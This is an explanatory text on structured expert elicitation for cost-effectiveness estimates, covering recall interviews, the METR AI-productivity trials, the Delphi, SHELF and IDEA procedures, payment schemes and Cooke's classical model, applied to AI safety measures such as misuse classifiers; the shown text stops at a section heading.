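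Interviewers can help people remember by wording questions well, as well as by bringing calendars, old emails and the code history. The study of bowel disease suggests giving specific dates and asking about particular types of care. In *Point-of-care core needle biopsy pathway for early diagnosis of lymph node masses*, researchers costing a diagnostic procedure asked 15 hospital staff only about the previous month, then compared the answers with procurement and spending records where they could. Those 15 were nearly everyone who worked in that area, and interviewers could cover a small AI safety team just as fully.

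A prompt should remind people of what they did without supplying the answer. When Wang and Lin's physicians could not remember a day, the interviewers told them the average arrival and leaving times they had given earlier. This may be why the physicians did no worse for the older week, despite having forgotten more of it. Filling gaps with a typical day gives a reasonable total for a typical week, but it would badly understate the week before a release, when everyone stayed late. Huebschmann and colleagues warn that automatic logs can be wrong too, since a software timer overstates the time spent on a task when someone leaves a window open and works on something else.

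The analyst should interview people separately, because in a group everyone may settle on the first number they hear. Suppose each of the six engineers in the invented example is typically wrong by 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, their average will typically be wrong by about 8 points, or $78,000. If five of them repeat the team lead's answer, the typical error stays at 20 points, or $192,000. Averaging doesn't reduce mistakes they all make, such as forgetting the same failed version.

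Interviewing people separately also reveals disagreements that the analyst can then discuss with them. For *The impact of HIV/SRH service integration on workload*, researchers interviewed clinic staff, observed them for a week while the staff filled in timesheets, and then interviewed them again about any discrepancies. An analyst can't observe a project that has ended, but can still ask an engineer why she remembers two weeks of data work when her colleague remembers six.

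### Asking for a range

Sometimes nobody saw the whole cost, and the analyst has to combine what several people know about parts of it. *Direct healthcare costs of non-metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer in Italy* (Borsoi, Ciani and colleagues, 2023) did this for a form of prostate cancer that resists hormone treatment but has not yet spread. Italy had no published figures on what care these patients received. The researchers first interviewed ten clinicians to find out which tests, visits and drugs to include. Six of the ten then spent around 20 minutes filling in a spreadsheet with the lowest, most likely and highest values for about 30 quantities, such as the number of outpatient visits a year.

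The researchers averaged the answers and multiplied them by official prices. The most likely values gave a cost of €4,710 per patient per year. The lowest values gave €2,243 and the highest €8,243, but these two totals are not the ends of a 90% interval. The cost would be €2,243 only if all the quantities were at their lowest together, which is very unlikely unless they are correlated.

The most likely total is itself probably too low. Borsoi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, drawing each quantity at random from a triangular distribution, which rises from the lowest value to a peak at the most likely one and falls to the highest. Only about 23% of the simulated costs were below €4,710, and half were above €5,048. The mean of a triangular distribution is

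(lowest + most likely + highest) ÷ 3,

and applying this to the three totals gives €5,065. The clinicians' high values were further from the most likely value than their low ones were. Software tasks have the same shape, because a two-week job can take six weeks but can't take less than none. An analyst who adds up everyone's most likely weeks will therefore tend to underestimate the project.

The clinicians' accuracy is hard to judge. A Swedish study based on registry data estimated the yearly cost at €7,474, and two American studies based on health records and insurance claims estimated it at roughly €25,000 to €30,000. Treatment and prices differ so much between these countries that the comparison can't confirm or refute the Italian figure. The clinicians gave much higher rates of severe urinary retention and major heart problems than the trials from which the researchers took these side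 effects. Borsoi and colleagues suggest that the clinicians' patients may differ from those in the trials. Doctors may also have especially clear memories of patients who ended up in hospital.

Even a rough figure from someone who did the work can be much better than an outsider's guess. AnimalHarmBench is a benchmark that tests whether AI models' answers encourage harm to animals. In a September 2025 comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Michael Dickens mentioned a rough model he had built to compare the benchmark's cost-effectiveness with that of ordinary animal advocacy. He warned that the inputs were largely made up. A contributor to the benchmark replied that it had cost about a tenth of what Dickens had assumed, and gave "30k" as a quick central estimate, mostly for the main contributors' time.

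The contributor's figure left out earlier work and later costs, and the contributor noted that AI companies might spend much more to implement the benchmark themselves. Some of the tenfold gap could therefore come from differences in which costs were counted. Still, if the estimated effect stays the same, a cost estimate one-tenth as large makes the benchmark look ten times as cost-effective. It would have been well worth messaging a contributor before building the model.

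### Remembering how much time something saved

Questions about time saved are much harder to answer than questions about time spent. For example, a lab might ask its engineers how much longer a round of safety testing would have taken without AI tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that tested how well people can answer such a question (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

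Sixteen developers took part in the study. They had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and contribute to. They listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers recorded their screens while they worked, and after each task they reported how long it had taken. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

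The researchers estimated the effect of AI with the equation

log *T* = *α* + *β* × *AI* + *δ* × log *F* + *ε*,

where *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and *ε* is the part that the equation leaves unexplained. The proportional change in time is then e^*β* − 1. The forecast is included to correct for difficulty. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the developers had expected those tasks to be slightly harder from the start. After the correction, the difference was 19%.

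| Source of the figure | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimates after the study | −20% |
| Forecasts by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecasts by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its exact size is uncertain, but the developers' estimate of a 20% saving is far outside that range. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI, and after weeks of experience they had barely changed their estimates.

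The developers seem to have reported their working time accurately. For the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on their own reports and 25% based on the length of the recordings. This agreement doesn't prove that every report was accurate, because a developer who overstated every task by a fifth would get the same percentage. In a separate analysis of how developers spent their time, the researchers excluded recordings whose length differed from the reported time by more than 20%. The developers also reported each task as they finished it, so the trial tested something closer to keeping a diary than to remembering last year's work.

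The developers were much worse at judging what AI had changed. The survey at the end asked how much faster or slower AI had made them. They could remember how long they had worked with AI and without it, but on different tasks, so they had to estimate how long the AI tasks would have taken without AI. Their answers were close to their original forecasts, which suggests that they were relying on what they already believed, though the trial can't confirm this. Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, quotes Rush as saying that the work does not fully address why the gap exists.

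The developers were wrong about whether AI saved time overall, but they could tell which tasks would take longer and which suited AI better. Their forecast times correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks done with AI and 0.59 for tasks done without it, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. An analyst can therefore put more trust in an engineer who says "the testing took eight weeks" than in one who says "it would have taken twelve without AI".

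The measured slowdown applies to early-2025 tools in projects the developers knew extremely well. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI and the new ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals for the change in time run from −38% to +9% for the returning developers and from −15% to +9% for the new ones, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

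METR did not consider these results reliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. The missing developers and tasks were likely those that AI helps most, so METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than it measured. It believes AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the experiment only very weak evidence of how much.

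People's own estimates of their productivity with AI have since grown much larger. By November 2026, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Such estimates are difficult partly because AI also changes which tasks people attempt, so METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the value of their work instead of their speed.

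The second experiment also showed that developers are finding it harder to report how long they spend on a task. Some now start an AI agent on one task and work on something else until it finishes. METR considers their reported times unreliable when they run several agents at once. An engineer who works this way may not know how many hours a safety test took, even if the analyst asks right away. She may still be able to say what share of her week she spent on the project, and the analyst can check the computing logs for how long the agents ran.

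## Choosing experts and running the elicitation

Analysts have to ask a panel of experts how many attackers a safety measure will stop and what it would cost a company that has never built one, because nobody can answer these questions from memory. The people who know a measure best usually work for the company that built it.

### Insiders and outsiders

An employee who built a misuse classifier may know which attacks got past it last month. She may also own shares in the company, and a confidentiality agreement may stop her from explaining her answer or taking part at all. An outside security researcher can speak freely, but has to guess the failure rate from what the company has published.

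Doctors who treat rare diseases are in much the same position as the employee. They are so few that drug developers keep consulting the same ones, and a doctor often has ties to several developers. *Recommended methods for the collection of clinical expert judgment in rare diseases* (Griffiths, Dunning and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to ask candidates about their commercial, intellectual and other conflicts of interest, publish the answers, and let candidates with conflicts take part. One author works for a drug company, and this advice suits drug companies. Still, a stricter rule could leave a panel with nobody who has treated the disease, and banning AI company staff would do similar damage to a panel on how a classifier fails.

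Bojke and colleagues want analysts to minimise conflicts of interest, record the ones that remain, and recruit people with a range of views so that their biases partly cancel. Biases cancel only if they point in different directions. Employees of three rival AI companies may all want safeguards to look effective, so adding someone from a fourth company would not help, but adding a researcher who campaigns for stricter regulation might. The analyst can also report estimates from company insiders and outsiders separately. If insiders think a classifier stops 70% of serious attackers and outsiders think 40%, readers should know about the gap, which could come from inside knowledge or from self-interest.

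Before the panel starts, the analyst should settle what insiders may disclose, ideally with the company's written permission. Other panellists can't examine an estimate given without reasons. An insider who can't give reasons may still be able to improve the wording of the questions.

In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues cite evidence that age, publications and recommendations from peers don't predict good judgement. Past performance on similar questions does, but analysts rarely have a record of it when they recruit experts, so the guide's main test is whether a person can understand the questions.

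### Panel size and mix

Most guidelines that Bojke and colleagues reviewed suggest five to ten experts. Hemming and colleagues aim for 10 to 20, while conceding that a group improves only slightly beyond 6 to 12. Simple statistics explain why. Suppose each expert's answer is typically wrong by an amount *σ*, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The typical error of the average of *n* experts is then

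*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*).

| Number of experts | Error of the average if *ρ* = 0.1 | Error of the average if *ρ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of *σ* | 100% of *σ* |
| 5 | 53% | 66% |
| 10 | 44% | 61% |
| 20 | 38% | 58% |
| Unlimited | 32% | 55% |

Five experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 do better than any number of experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. People who trained together and read the same papers probably make many of the same mistakes, so adding a biosecurity specialist from another country may improve the estimate more than adding five red-teamers from one firm.

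Different experts can answer different questions. In one of the cost-effectiveness studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed, geneticists estimated the accuracy of a genetic test and cardiologists estimated how the disease would progress. Similarly, red-teamers could judge how many attackers get past a classifier, and weapons specialists could judge how useful the resulting help would be to those attackers.

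Experts can also answer in sequence. In *Health Opportunity Costs*, Soares, Sculpher and Claxton (2020) asked 28 clinical experts how changes in British health spending affect people's health. They then showed a summary of the answers to 25 people with policy responsibilities, who gave their own estimates. An AI panel could have technical staff answer first and outsiders second, so that the outsiders could discount answers they found self-serving.

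Anonymity makes it easier for a junior engineer to contradict her manager. According to Griffiths and colleagues, it can also relieve the pressure on specialists in rare diseases, who feel a heavy responsibility when their judgement may decide whether patients get a drug. In a field as small as AI safety, though, colleagues may recognise an expert from the reasons she gives, so the analyst may need to reword them.

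### Paying for accuracy or honesty

A flat fee gives experts no financial reason to think hard. If the true value will soon be known, the analyst can use a *proper scoring rule*, a payment formula under which experts expect to earn most by reporting what they believe. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that such a rule still works if the analyst has only some chance of learning the truth. An analyst with ten questions and the budget to test one could therefore choose one at random after the experts have answered, test it, and pay them according to their answers to that question.

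This breaks down for catastrophes. An expert who expects no payment after a disaster earns most by putting its probability at zero.

An analyst could pay experts for agreeing with each other when nobody can check the answer, but this discourages experts from revealing what only they know. In Lehmann's example, a person who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph earns more by writing "lynx", because others probably won't know the species. A red-teamer who knows of an unpublished weakness in a classifier would have the same reason to ignore it when answering.

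In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a cleverer payment, the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The respondent then earns two scores. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating truth telling*, define the first, the information score, as

log (actual share who gave that answer ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares).

The first score is positive if an answer is more common than people predicted. The second score rewards good predictions. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of the actual share times log (predicted share ÷ actual share). A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other prediction scores less. The payment depends on a weighted sum of the two scores.

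Here is an invented example of why honesty pays. Several hundred engineers each privately judge a classifier to be weak or strong. They all start out believing that either 60% or 20% of them will judge it weak, with equal probability. An engineer who finds it weak should take her own opinion as evidence for the 60% case. By Bayes' rule she gives that case a probability of 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%, and so predicts that 50% of the others will answer "weak". An engineer who finds it strong predicts 33%. If everyone answers honestly, the information scores are:

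| Answer | Score if 60% find it weak | Score if 20% find it weak | Expected by someone who finds it weak | Expected by someone who finds it strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Weak" | 0.34 | −0.59 | **0.11** | −0.28 |
| "Strong" | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | **0.05** |

Both kinds of engineer expect to earn more by telling the truth. People who hold an opinion think it is more common than other people do, so each engineer believes the others have underestimated how many share her view.

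*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists four assumptions behind its proof. Respondents start with the same beliefs about how common each opinion might be. They are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter who holds which opinion. Once the true share holding each opinion is known, one person's opinion reveals nothing more about another's. The group is large enough that no single answer changes the shares much. Each respondent must also expect the others to be honest. These assumptions don't fit a panel of eight AI safety researchers well if three of them used to share an office, because the group is small and the former officemates may have influenced each other's opinions.

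Even in a large group, the truth serum's reward for honesty can become very small. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) lists two conditions from Prelec's paper under which this happens: when people already know how common each answer is, and when they give the same answer for different reasons. Both seem likely in a field whose members argue in public. The serum also rewards honesty, not accuracy, so if everyone has read the same misleading benchmark, their honest answers will all be wrong.

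Lehmann reviewed more than 25 payment schemes of this kind and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. There is little evidence that they work, and most are too complicated for respondents to understand, which defeats the purpose of an incentive. He is more hopeful about simple ones. In *reciprocal scoring*, experts work in groups and earn more the closer their group's median is to another group's. Karger and colleagues tested a version with 1,284 people recruited online. They paid some of them for predicting the answers of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, and those participants forecast more accurately than participants without this incentive. But they may have tried to guess what better forecasters would think, and two groups of AI specialists would have no better forecasters to imitate. For a small panel, it is probably better to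 pay experts a fee for their time and a bonus on a few questions that the analyst can check.

### Anchoring, availability and overconfidence

Payment won't correct errors that experts don't know they are making, such as *anchoring*, in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), the statistician O'Hagan describes demonstrating this to people taking his courses. He asked them how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely it was that the count was more than 2 million. A random half of each class saw the 8 million question first, and on average they gave higher probabilities for both questions than those who saw the 2 million question first. The pattern held in all ten courses, with one small exception. An analyst who asks "Does the classifier stop more than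 90% of attacks?" before asking for an estimate will probably get a higher estimate.

*Availability* is the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. A tester who broke a classifier last week may overestimate attackers' success rate, while a colleague who has watched the classifier block thousands of requests may underestimate that rate. The usual remedy is an evidence dossier, a short summary of the relevant data that every expert reads. The dossier can also create an anchor, so procedures differ on when to hand it out. O'Hagan gives it to experts before they make any estimate, while Hemming and colleagues withhold background information until everyone has answered once. A dossier that includes raw test results but nobody's overall estimate may largely avoid both problems.

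Experts also tend to be overconfident. O'Hagan reports that in some studies as few as 65% of people's 95% intervals contained the true value. Researchers may have overstated the problem by choosing questions with surprising answers, but people seem to have trouble telling high probabilities apart. O'Hagan asked one class how long a taxi ride to Heathrow Airport might take. Some students first gave a time they were 95% sure the trip would not exceed, and others gave one they were "almost sure" about. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes.

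The wording of a question can reduce overconfidence. In their study of health spending, Soares and colleagues asked for 80% intervals because earlier research had found less overconfidence in them than in 95% intervals. They also asked for the lower and upper limits in separate questions, which seems to produce wider ranges than asking for both together.

The evidence for training is weaker. Bojke and colleagues found only suggestions in the literature that training reduces anchoring and overconfidence. But experts do need to understand the task. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried to elicit probabilities by email, it sent detailed written instructions, and the answers showed that the experts had either not read or not understood them.

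### Three forms of question

In the first form, an analyst may ask for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, but O'Hagan considers it unwise to rely on the outer two because people judge extreme probabilities badly. He instead asks for the lowest and highest plausible values, to make experts consider the whole range, and then for the median. Finally he asks for the quartiles, which split the range into four equally likely parts. An expert can find these by asking herself whether she would be equally happy to bet on any of the four.

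The second is the *four-step question*. For the work needed to build a classifier, it would read:

1. What is the lowest plausible number of person-weeks?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

Because experts choose different levels of confidence, the analyst has to rescale the intervals before comparing them. With a best guess *B*, a lowest value *L*, a highest value *U*, a stated confidence *C* and a target confidence *S*, Hemming and colleagues use

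new lower limit = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S* ÷ *C*

new upper limit = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S* ÷ *C*.

If an expert gives a lowest value of 10 weeks, a highest of 40, a best guess of 20 and 60% confidence in that range, the 90% interval runs from 20 − 10 × 1.5 = 5 weeks to 20 + 20 × 1.5 = 50 weeks. Hemming and colleagues cite an experiment in which this format reduced overconfidence, but the rescaling is crude. With a bell-shaped distribution on each side of the best guess, going from 60% to 90% confidence stretches the interval by a factor of 1.95 rather than 1.5, so the upper limit would be 59 weeks. Hemming and colleagues use the formula mainly to draw graphs for discussion, which is reasonable, but an analyst who puts the limits in a cost model may understate the uncertainty.

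The third form uses *chips and bins*. The analyst divides the plausible range into bins, such as 0–10 weeks and 10–20 weeks, and the expert distributes 20 chips among them. Each chip stands for a 5% probability, so six chips in the 10–20 bin mean a 30% chance. Experts find this easy, and they can see the shape of their uncertainty as they build it. O'Hagan warns that they may arrange the chips to look nice, and that people tend to spread probability too evenly over the bins they are given. When he asked a class how many medals China would win at the next Olympics, those given a single bin for "less than 60" assigned it 7.7% on average, while those given two bins for the same range assigned them 10.4% in total. The sample was small, but the result fits older experiments.

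In their experiments with simulated patients, Bojke and colleagues also compared quantile questions with chips and bins, and found both formats about equally accurate. Participants somewhat preferred the chips, but in a pilot from Soares and colleagues' review, two of three experts preferred giving 95% intervals. An analyst can therefore choose whichever format the panel finds easier, which is probably chips and bins for people without statistical training.

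### From three quantiles to a distribution

A cost-effectiveness model needs a probability for every possible cost, so the analyst fits a curve to each expert's answers. Suppose an engineer estimates what it would cost her company to build a classifier, and gives a 5% quantile of $250,000, a median of $500,000 and a 95% quantile of $1,200,000. The high value is much further from the median than the low one, which suggests a *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution also rules out negative costs.

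A log-normal distribution has two parameters, the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the logarithm. Its quantiles satisfy

log(quantile) = *μ* + *σ* × *z*,

where *z* is −1.645 for the 5% quantile, 0 for the median and 1.645 for the 95% quantile. In thousands of dollars, the natural logarithms of her answers are 5.521, 6.215 and 7.090. Three answers can't usually fit two parameters exactly, so the analyst chooses the values that minimise the sum of squared errors:

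*μ* = (5.521 + 6.215 + 7.090) ÷ 3 = 6.275

*σ* = (7.090 − 5.521) ÷ (2 × 1.645) = 0.477.

| | Engineer's answer | Fitted log-normal | Fitted normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile | $250,000 | $243,000 | $175,000 |
| Median | $500,000 | $531,000 | $650,000 |
| 95% quantile | $1,200,000 | $1,164,000 | $1,125,000 |

The normal distribution puts the median much too high and gives about a 1% chance that the classifier's cost is negative. The log-normal's mean is e^(*μ* + *σ*²/2), or about $595,000. An analyst who budgeted for the engineer's median of $500,000 would therefore overspend on average, even if the engineer is perfectly calibrated.

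Next the analyst shows her what the curve implies, such as a 9% chance that the cost exceeds $1 million. If that seems too low to her, she can change her answers. The analyst can also test how much the choice of curve matters. A log-normal that matches only her two lower answers has a 95% quantile of $1 million, and one that matches only the upper two has a 5% quantile of $208,000. Soares, Sculpher and Claxton also had three answers per quantity, and planned to fit two alternative distributions to each expert's answers so that their results would reflect uncertainty about the choice of distribution.

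### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

An analyst who consults several experts has to decide whether they should talk to each other and whether they have to agree. The three main procedures differ on this.

In *Delphi*, experts answer a questionnaire separately. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually with some of the reasons, and the experts answer again. Some versions continue until the group reaches a set level of agreement, while others stop after two or three rounds and combine the final answers by a formula. The experts remain anonymous and usually don't meet, so nobody can dominate by rank or volume, but they also have little chance to question each other. Griffiths and colleagues describe a panel of 15 haemophilia specialists that held its third round live, after a discussion, which saved several weeks.

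The *Sheffield Elicitation Framework*, or SHELF, relies on a meeting. The experts first agree on an exact definition of the quantity, review the dossier and practise on another question. Then they take these steps:

1. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values. The facilitator asks them to imagine a report that the true value is just outside this range. An expert who would believe the report should widen the range.
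2. Each expert privately writes down a median and quartiles.
3. The facilitator reveals all the answers, and the experts explain their differences.
4. The group agrees on the probabilities that a rational impartial observer would give after hearing the discussion.
5. The facilitator fits a curve, shows the group what it implies, and changes it if they object.

Experts can agree on what the imaginary observer would believe without giving up their own opinions. In step 4 the facilitator picks three values and asks what probability the observer would give to the quantity exceeding each one. If the facilitator asked for the observer's median, the experts might just bargain over their own medians. O'Hagan writes that in his experience no group has failed to agree. This is good evidence that the method is practical, but it doesn't show that the agreed answers are accurate.

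A British workshop in July 2014 shows what can go wrong even with an expert facilitator. O'Hagan led five specialists in estimating how the rate of long-term illness among people over 85 would change by 2035. The group spent the morning on training, practice and evidence. In the afternoon they gave a 20% chance that the rate would rise by more than 4%, although only one of the five had privately put the chance below 25%. O'Hagan questioned this at the time and the experts had reasons, but the written record doesn't include them, so a reader can't tell whether the discussion produced a good argument or just made the group more confident.

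He therefore considers an experienced facilitator essential. The SHELF website, however, suggests that an untrained person who follows the documentation carefully should be able to run a competent elicitation. An analyst who tries this without training should probably start with a question that doesn't matter much.

*IDEA* stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts research the questions and answer them privately, usually in the four-step form. The organiser then sends graphs that show everyone's answers under codenames. The experts discuss why their answers differ, then each gives a second private estimate. They don't have to agree, and the organiser averages the final answers. Most of this can happen remotely. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation, then two to six weeks to collect the answers. If the experts meet in person, they allow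 at most 15 to 20 questions a day.

In one example, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Their first estimates averaged 10.16 because one expert gave a far higher number than the others, who all answered 0.50 or less. After a discussion, three experts changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14. The discussion clearly helped, but much of the improvement came from correcting one answer, and the median of the first round would already have been at most 0.50.

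In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) found that the group average almost always beat individual experts across their case study. Discussion improved the answers further, partly by clearing up what the questions meant. Bojke and colleagues tested a Delphi-style step, in which participants saw a summary of a group's answers and could revise their own. Those who revised were no more accurate than those who didn't. The results may differ because experts learn more from hearing each other's reasons than from seeing each other's estimates.

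| | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Written and limited | Long, led by a facilitator | One round, often remote |
| Agreement | Required in some versions | Required, on an observer's view | Not required |
| Usual panel | 4 to 8, or many more | 4 to 8 | 10 to 20 |
| Suits | Large or scattered panels; fear of contradicting a superior | A few crucial quantities; experts who can spare a day | Scattered panels with real disagreements to explore |

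O'Hagan says nobody can tell which procedure is most accurate, because no one has randomly assigned enough real experts to each and then learned the true answers. An AI safety panel that mixes employees of rival companies might find IDEA easiest, because they can argue under codenames and no company has to agree to a shared estimate. SHELF also requires more careful recruitment. O'Hagan advises against inviting someone who will defer to another panellist, which rules out pairing an engineer with her manager. An eminent expert who won't listen can send written comments instead of joining the panel.

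### What health care recommends and what analysts do

Bojke and colleagues drew up a *reference case*, a standard set of methods, for eliciting expert judgement to inform decisions about paying for treatments. They recommend at least five experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject. The analyst should test the questions on a few people first, train the experts, and meet them face to face if possible. Each expert answers alone before any discussion and records their reasons. The analyst then fits a distribution to each expert's answers and averages the distributions with equal weights.

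Separate answers are preferable because doctors in different hospitals see different patients, so a forced consensus would erase the information in their disagreement. Engineers at two AI companies may likewise disagree about classifiers because their companies' classifiers differ. Equal weighting is mostly for convenience. The main alternative is Cooke's classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Bojke and colleagues doubted that analysts in health care could find suitable questions.

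Actual practice is much looser. Of the 21 elicitations that Soares and colleagues reviewed, 14 collected experts' answers separately, and nearly all of those combined them mathematically. Three sought consensus, but none explained how they reached it. Only five were explicit about training, and two tried to avoid experts with a stake in the result. None reported how many of the people invited agreed to take part. One expert wrote "I don't know, this isn't my area of research" next to extremely confident probabilities. Some teams still got a lot done quickly. One obtained estimates of 18 uncertain quantities in two hours, after a two-hour training session.

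Practice had not improved much by 2025. In *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, Forsyth, Uttley and colleagues (2025) looked at how analysts use experts to predict survival beyond the end of a clinical trial. They found six published studies, and four submissions to England's NICE from the year to October 2024. None of the six studies declared its experts' conflicts of interest, and one had recruited all its experts from among the trial's investigators. Only three used the probability distributions that the elicitation was meant to produce. The others used the experts' answers only to rule out implausible survival curves. Forsyth and colleagues conclude that current methods and reporting are "not fit for purpose".

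Structured elicitation is seldom used for rare diseases, where data are scarcest. Of the 112 papers Griffiths and colleagues found that used expert judgement, only 2% used a structured procedure. One reason is limited time, since the same few specialists have to fill many gaps in the data. Griffiths and colleagues therefore suggest saving the demanding methods for the quantities that most affect the decision and using a quick survey for the rest.

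O'Hagan describes a simple way to find those quantities, and the European Food Safety Authority recommends it. The analyst makes a rough estimate and a likely range for each input, then varies one input at a time to see how much the result changes. For example, in the formula for the number of incidents a classifier prevents, the likely ranges might be 10 to 40 serious attackers, a fall of 40 to 70 percentage points in the share who get useful help, and a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 that such help leads to an incident. Across these ranges, the first input changes the answer by a factor of 4, the second by less than 2, and the third by 100. The panel should spend most of its day on the third, even though the experts have the least experience with it.

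## Scoring experts against known answers and combining their judgements

When eight experts each give a distribution for the same quantity, the analyst has to combine them into one. Averaging them with equal weights is simple, but it gives an overconfident expert as much influence as a careful one. In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed a method he called the *classical model*, which tests the experts first. Besides the target questions, which nobody can answer for certain, each expert answers several *seed questions*, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst then gives more weight on the target questions to the experts who did well on the seed questions.

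### The calibration score

For each seed question, an expert gives her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible values into four bands. If she is perfectly calibrated, the true value has a 5% chance of falling in each outer band and a 45% chance of falling in each inner one. Call these probabilities *p*. The analyst counts the share *s* of true values that fell in each band and measures the mismatch with the *relative entropy*,

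*I*(*s*|*p*) = Σ *s* × log(*s* ÷ *p*),

where the sum runs over the four bands, log is the natural logarithm and an empty band adds nothing. *I* is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert can do badly by chance, especially on a few questions. For such an expert, 2*nI* roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, where *n* is the number of seed questions. Any expert's calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds her own 2*nI*. A score of 0.10 therefore means that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly about 10% of the time.

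Suppose an engineer estimates how many hours each of ten finished projects took. Going from the lowest band to the highest, the numbers of true values are 2, 3, 3 and 2, where perfect calibration would give 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 on average. Then

*I* = 2 × 0.2 × log(0.2 ÷ 0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × log(0.3 ÷ 0.45) = 0.31

2*nI* = 2 × 10 × 0.31 = 6.2

calibration score = 0.10.

Her 90% intervals contained only six of the ten true values, but by the usual 5% standard this could still be bad luck. The score is also too lenient, because the chi-squared distribution fits poorly with ten questions, as *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) shows. An exact calculation, covering every way that ten true values could fall into the four bands, gives a chance of 0.06 instead of 0.10.

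The highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because no band can contain half a true value. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into the difference between, say, 0.39 and 0.83, but they regard a score below about 0.05 as a sign of poor calibration. Most experts score below that. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) gathered 49 studies on subjects from volcanoes to children's health insurance, and only 133 of the 516 experts passed at the 5% level. Most panels included one or two who passed.

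### The information score and the weights

An expert could pass the calibration test with intervals so wide that they are useless, so the classical model also scores how much her answers narrow things down. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's quantiles and the true value, then extends it by 10% at both ends. If *r* is the share of this range that each band covers, the information score is

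Σ *p* × log(*p* ÷ *r*),

averaged over the questions. An expert who spreads her probability evenly over the range scores zero. In an example from Hanea and Nane, where the range is 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14. The score measures how concentrated the probability is, which is not quite the same as the width of the interval. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

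An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score,

or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off. Here is an invented panel, with the engineer from the example above as expert A:

| Expert | True values in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 23% |
| B | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 76% |
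| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 1% |

Expert C is the most precise but has almost no influence, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each possible value, scores the resulting combination on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product.

Weighting experts by their scores often gives one expert all the weight. When the weights could vary by question, this happened in 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2017) examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. On a panel drawn from rival AI companies, that would mean adopting one company's answer, so the analyst should get everyone to agree to the weighting rule before anyone sees the scores.

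### Averaging probabilities, quantiles or medians

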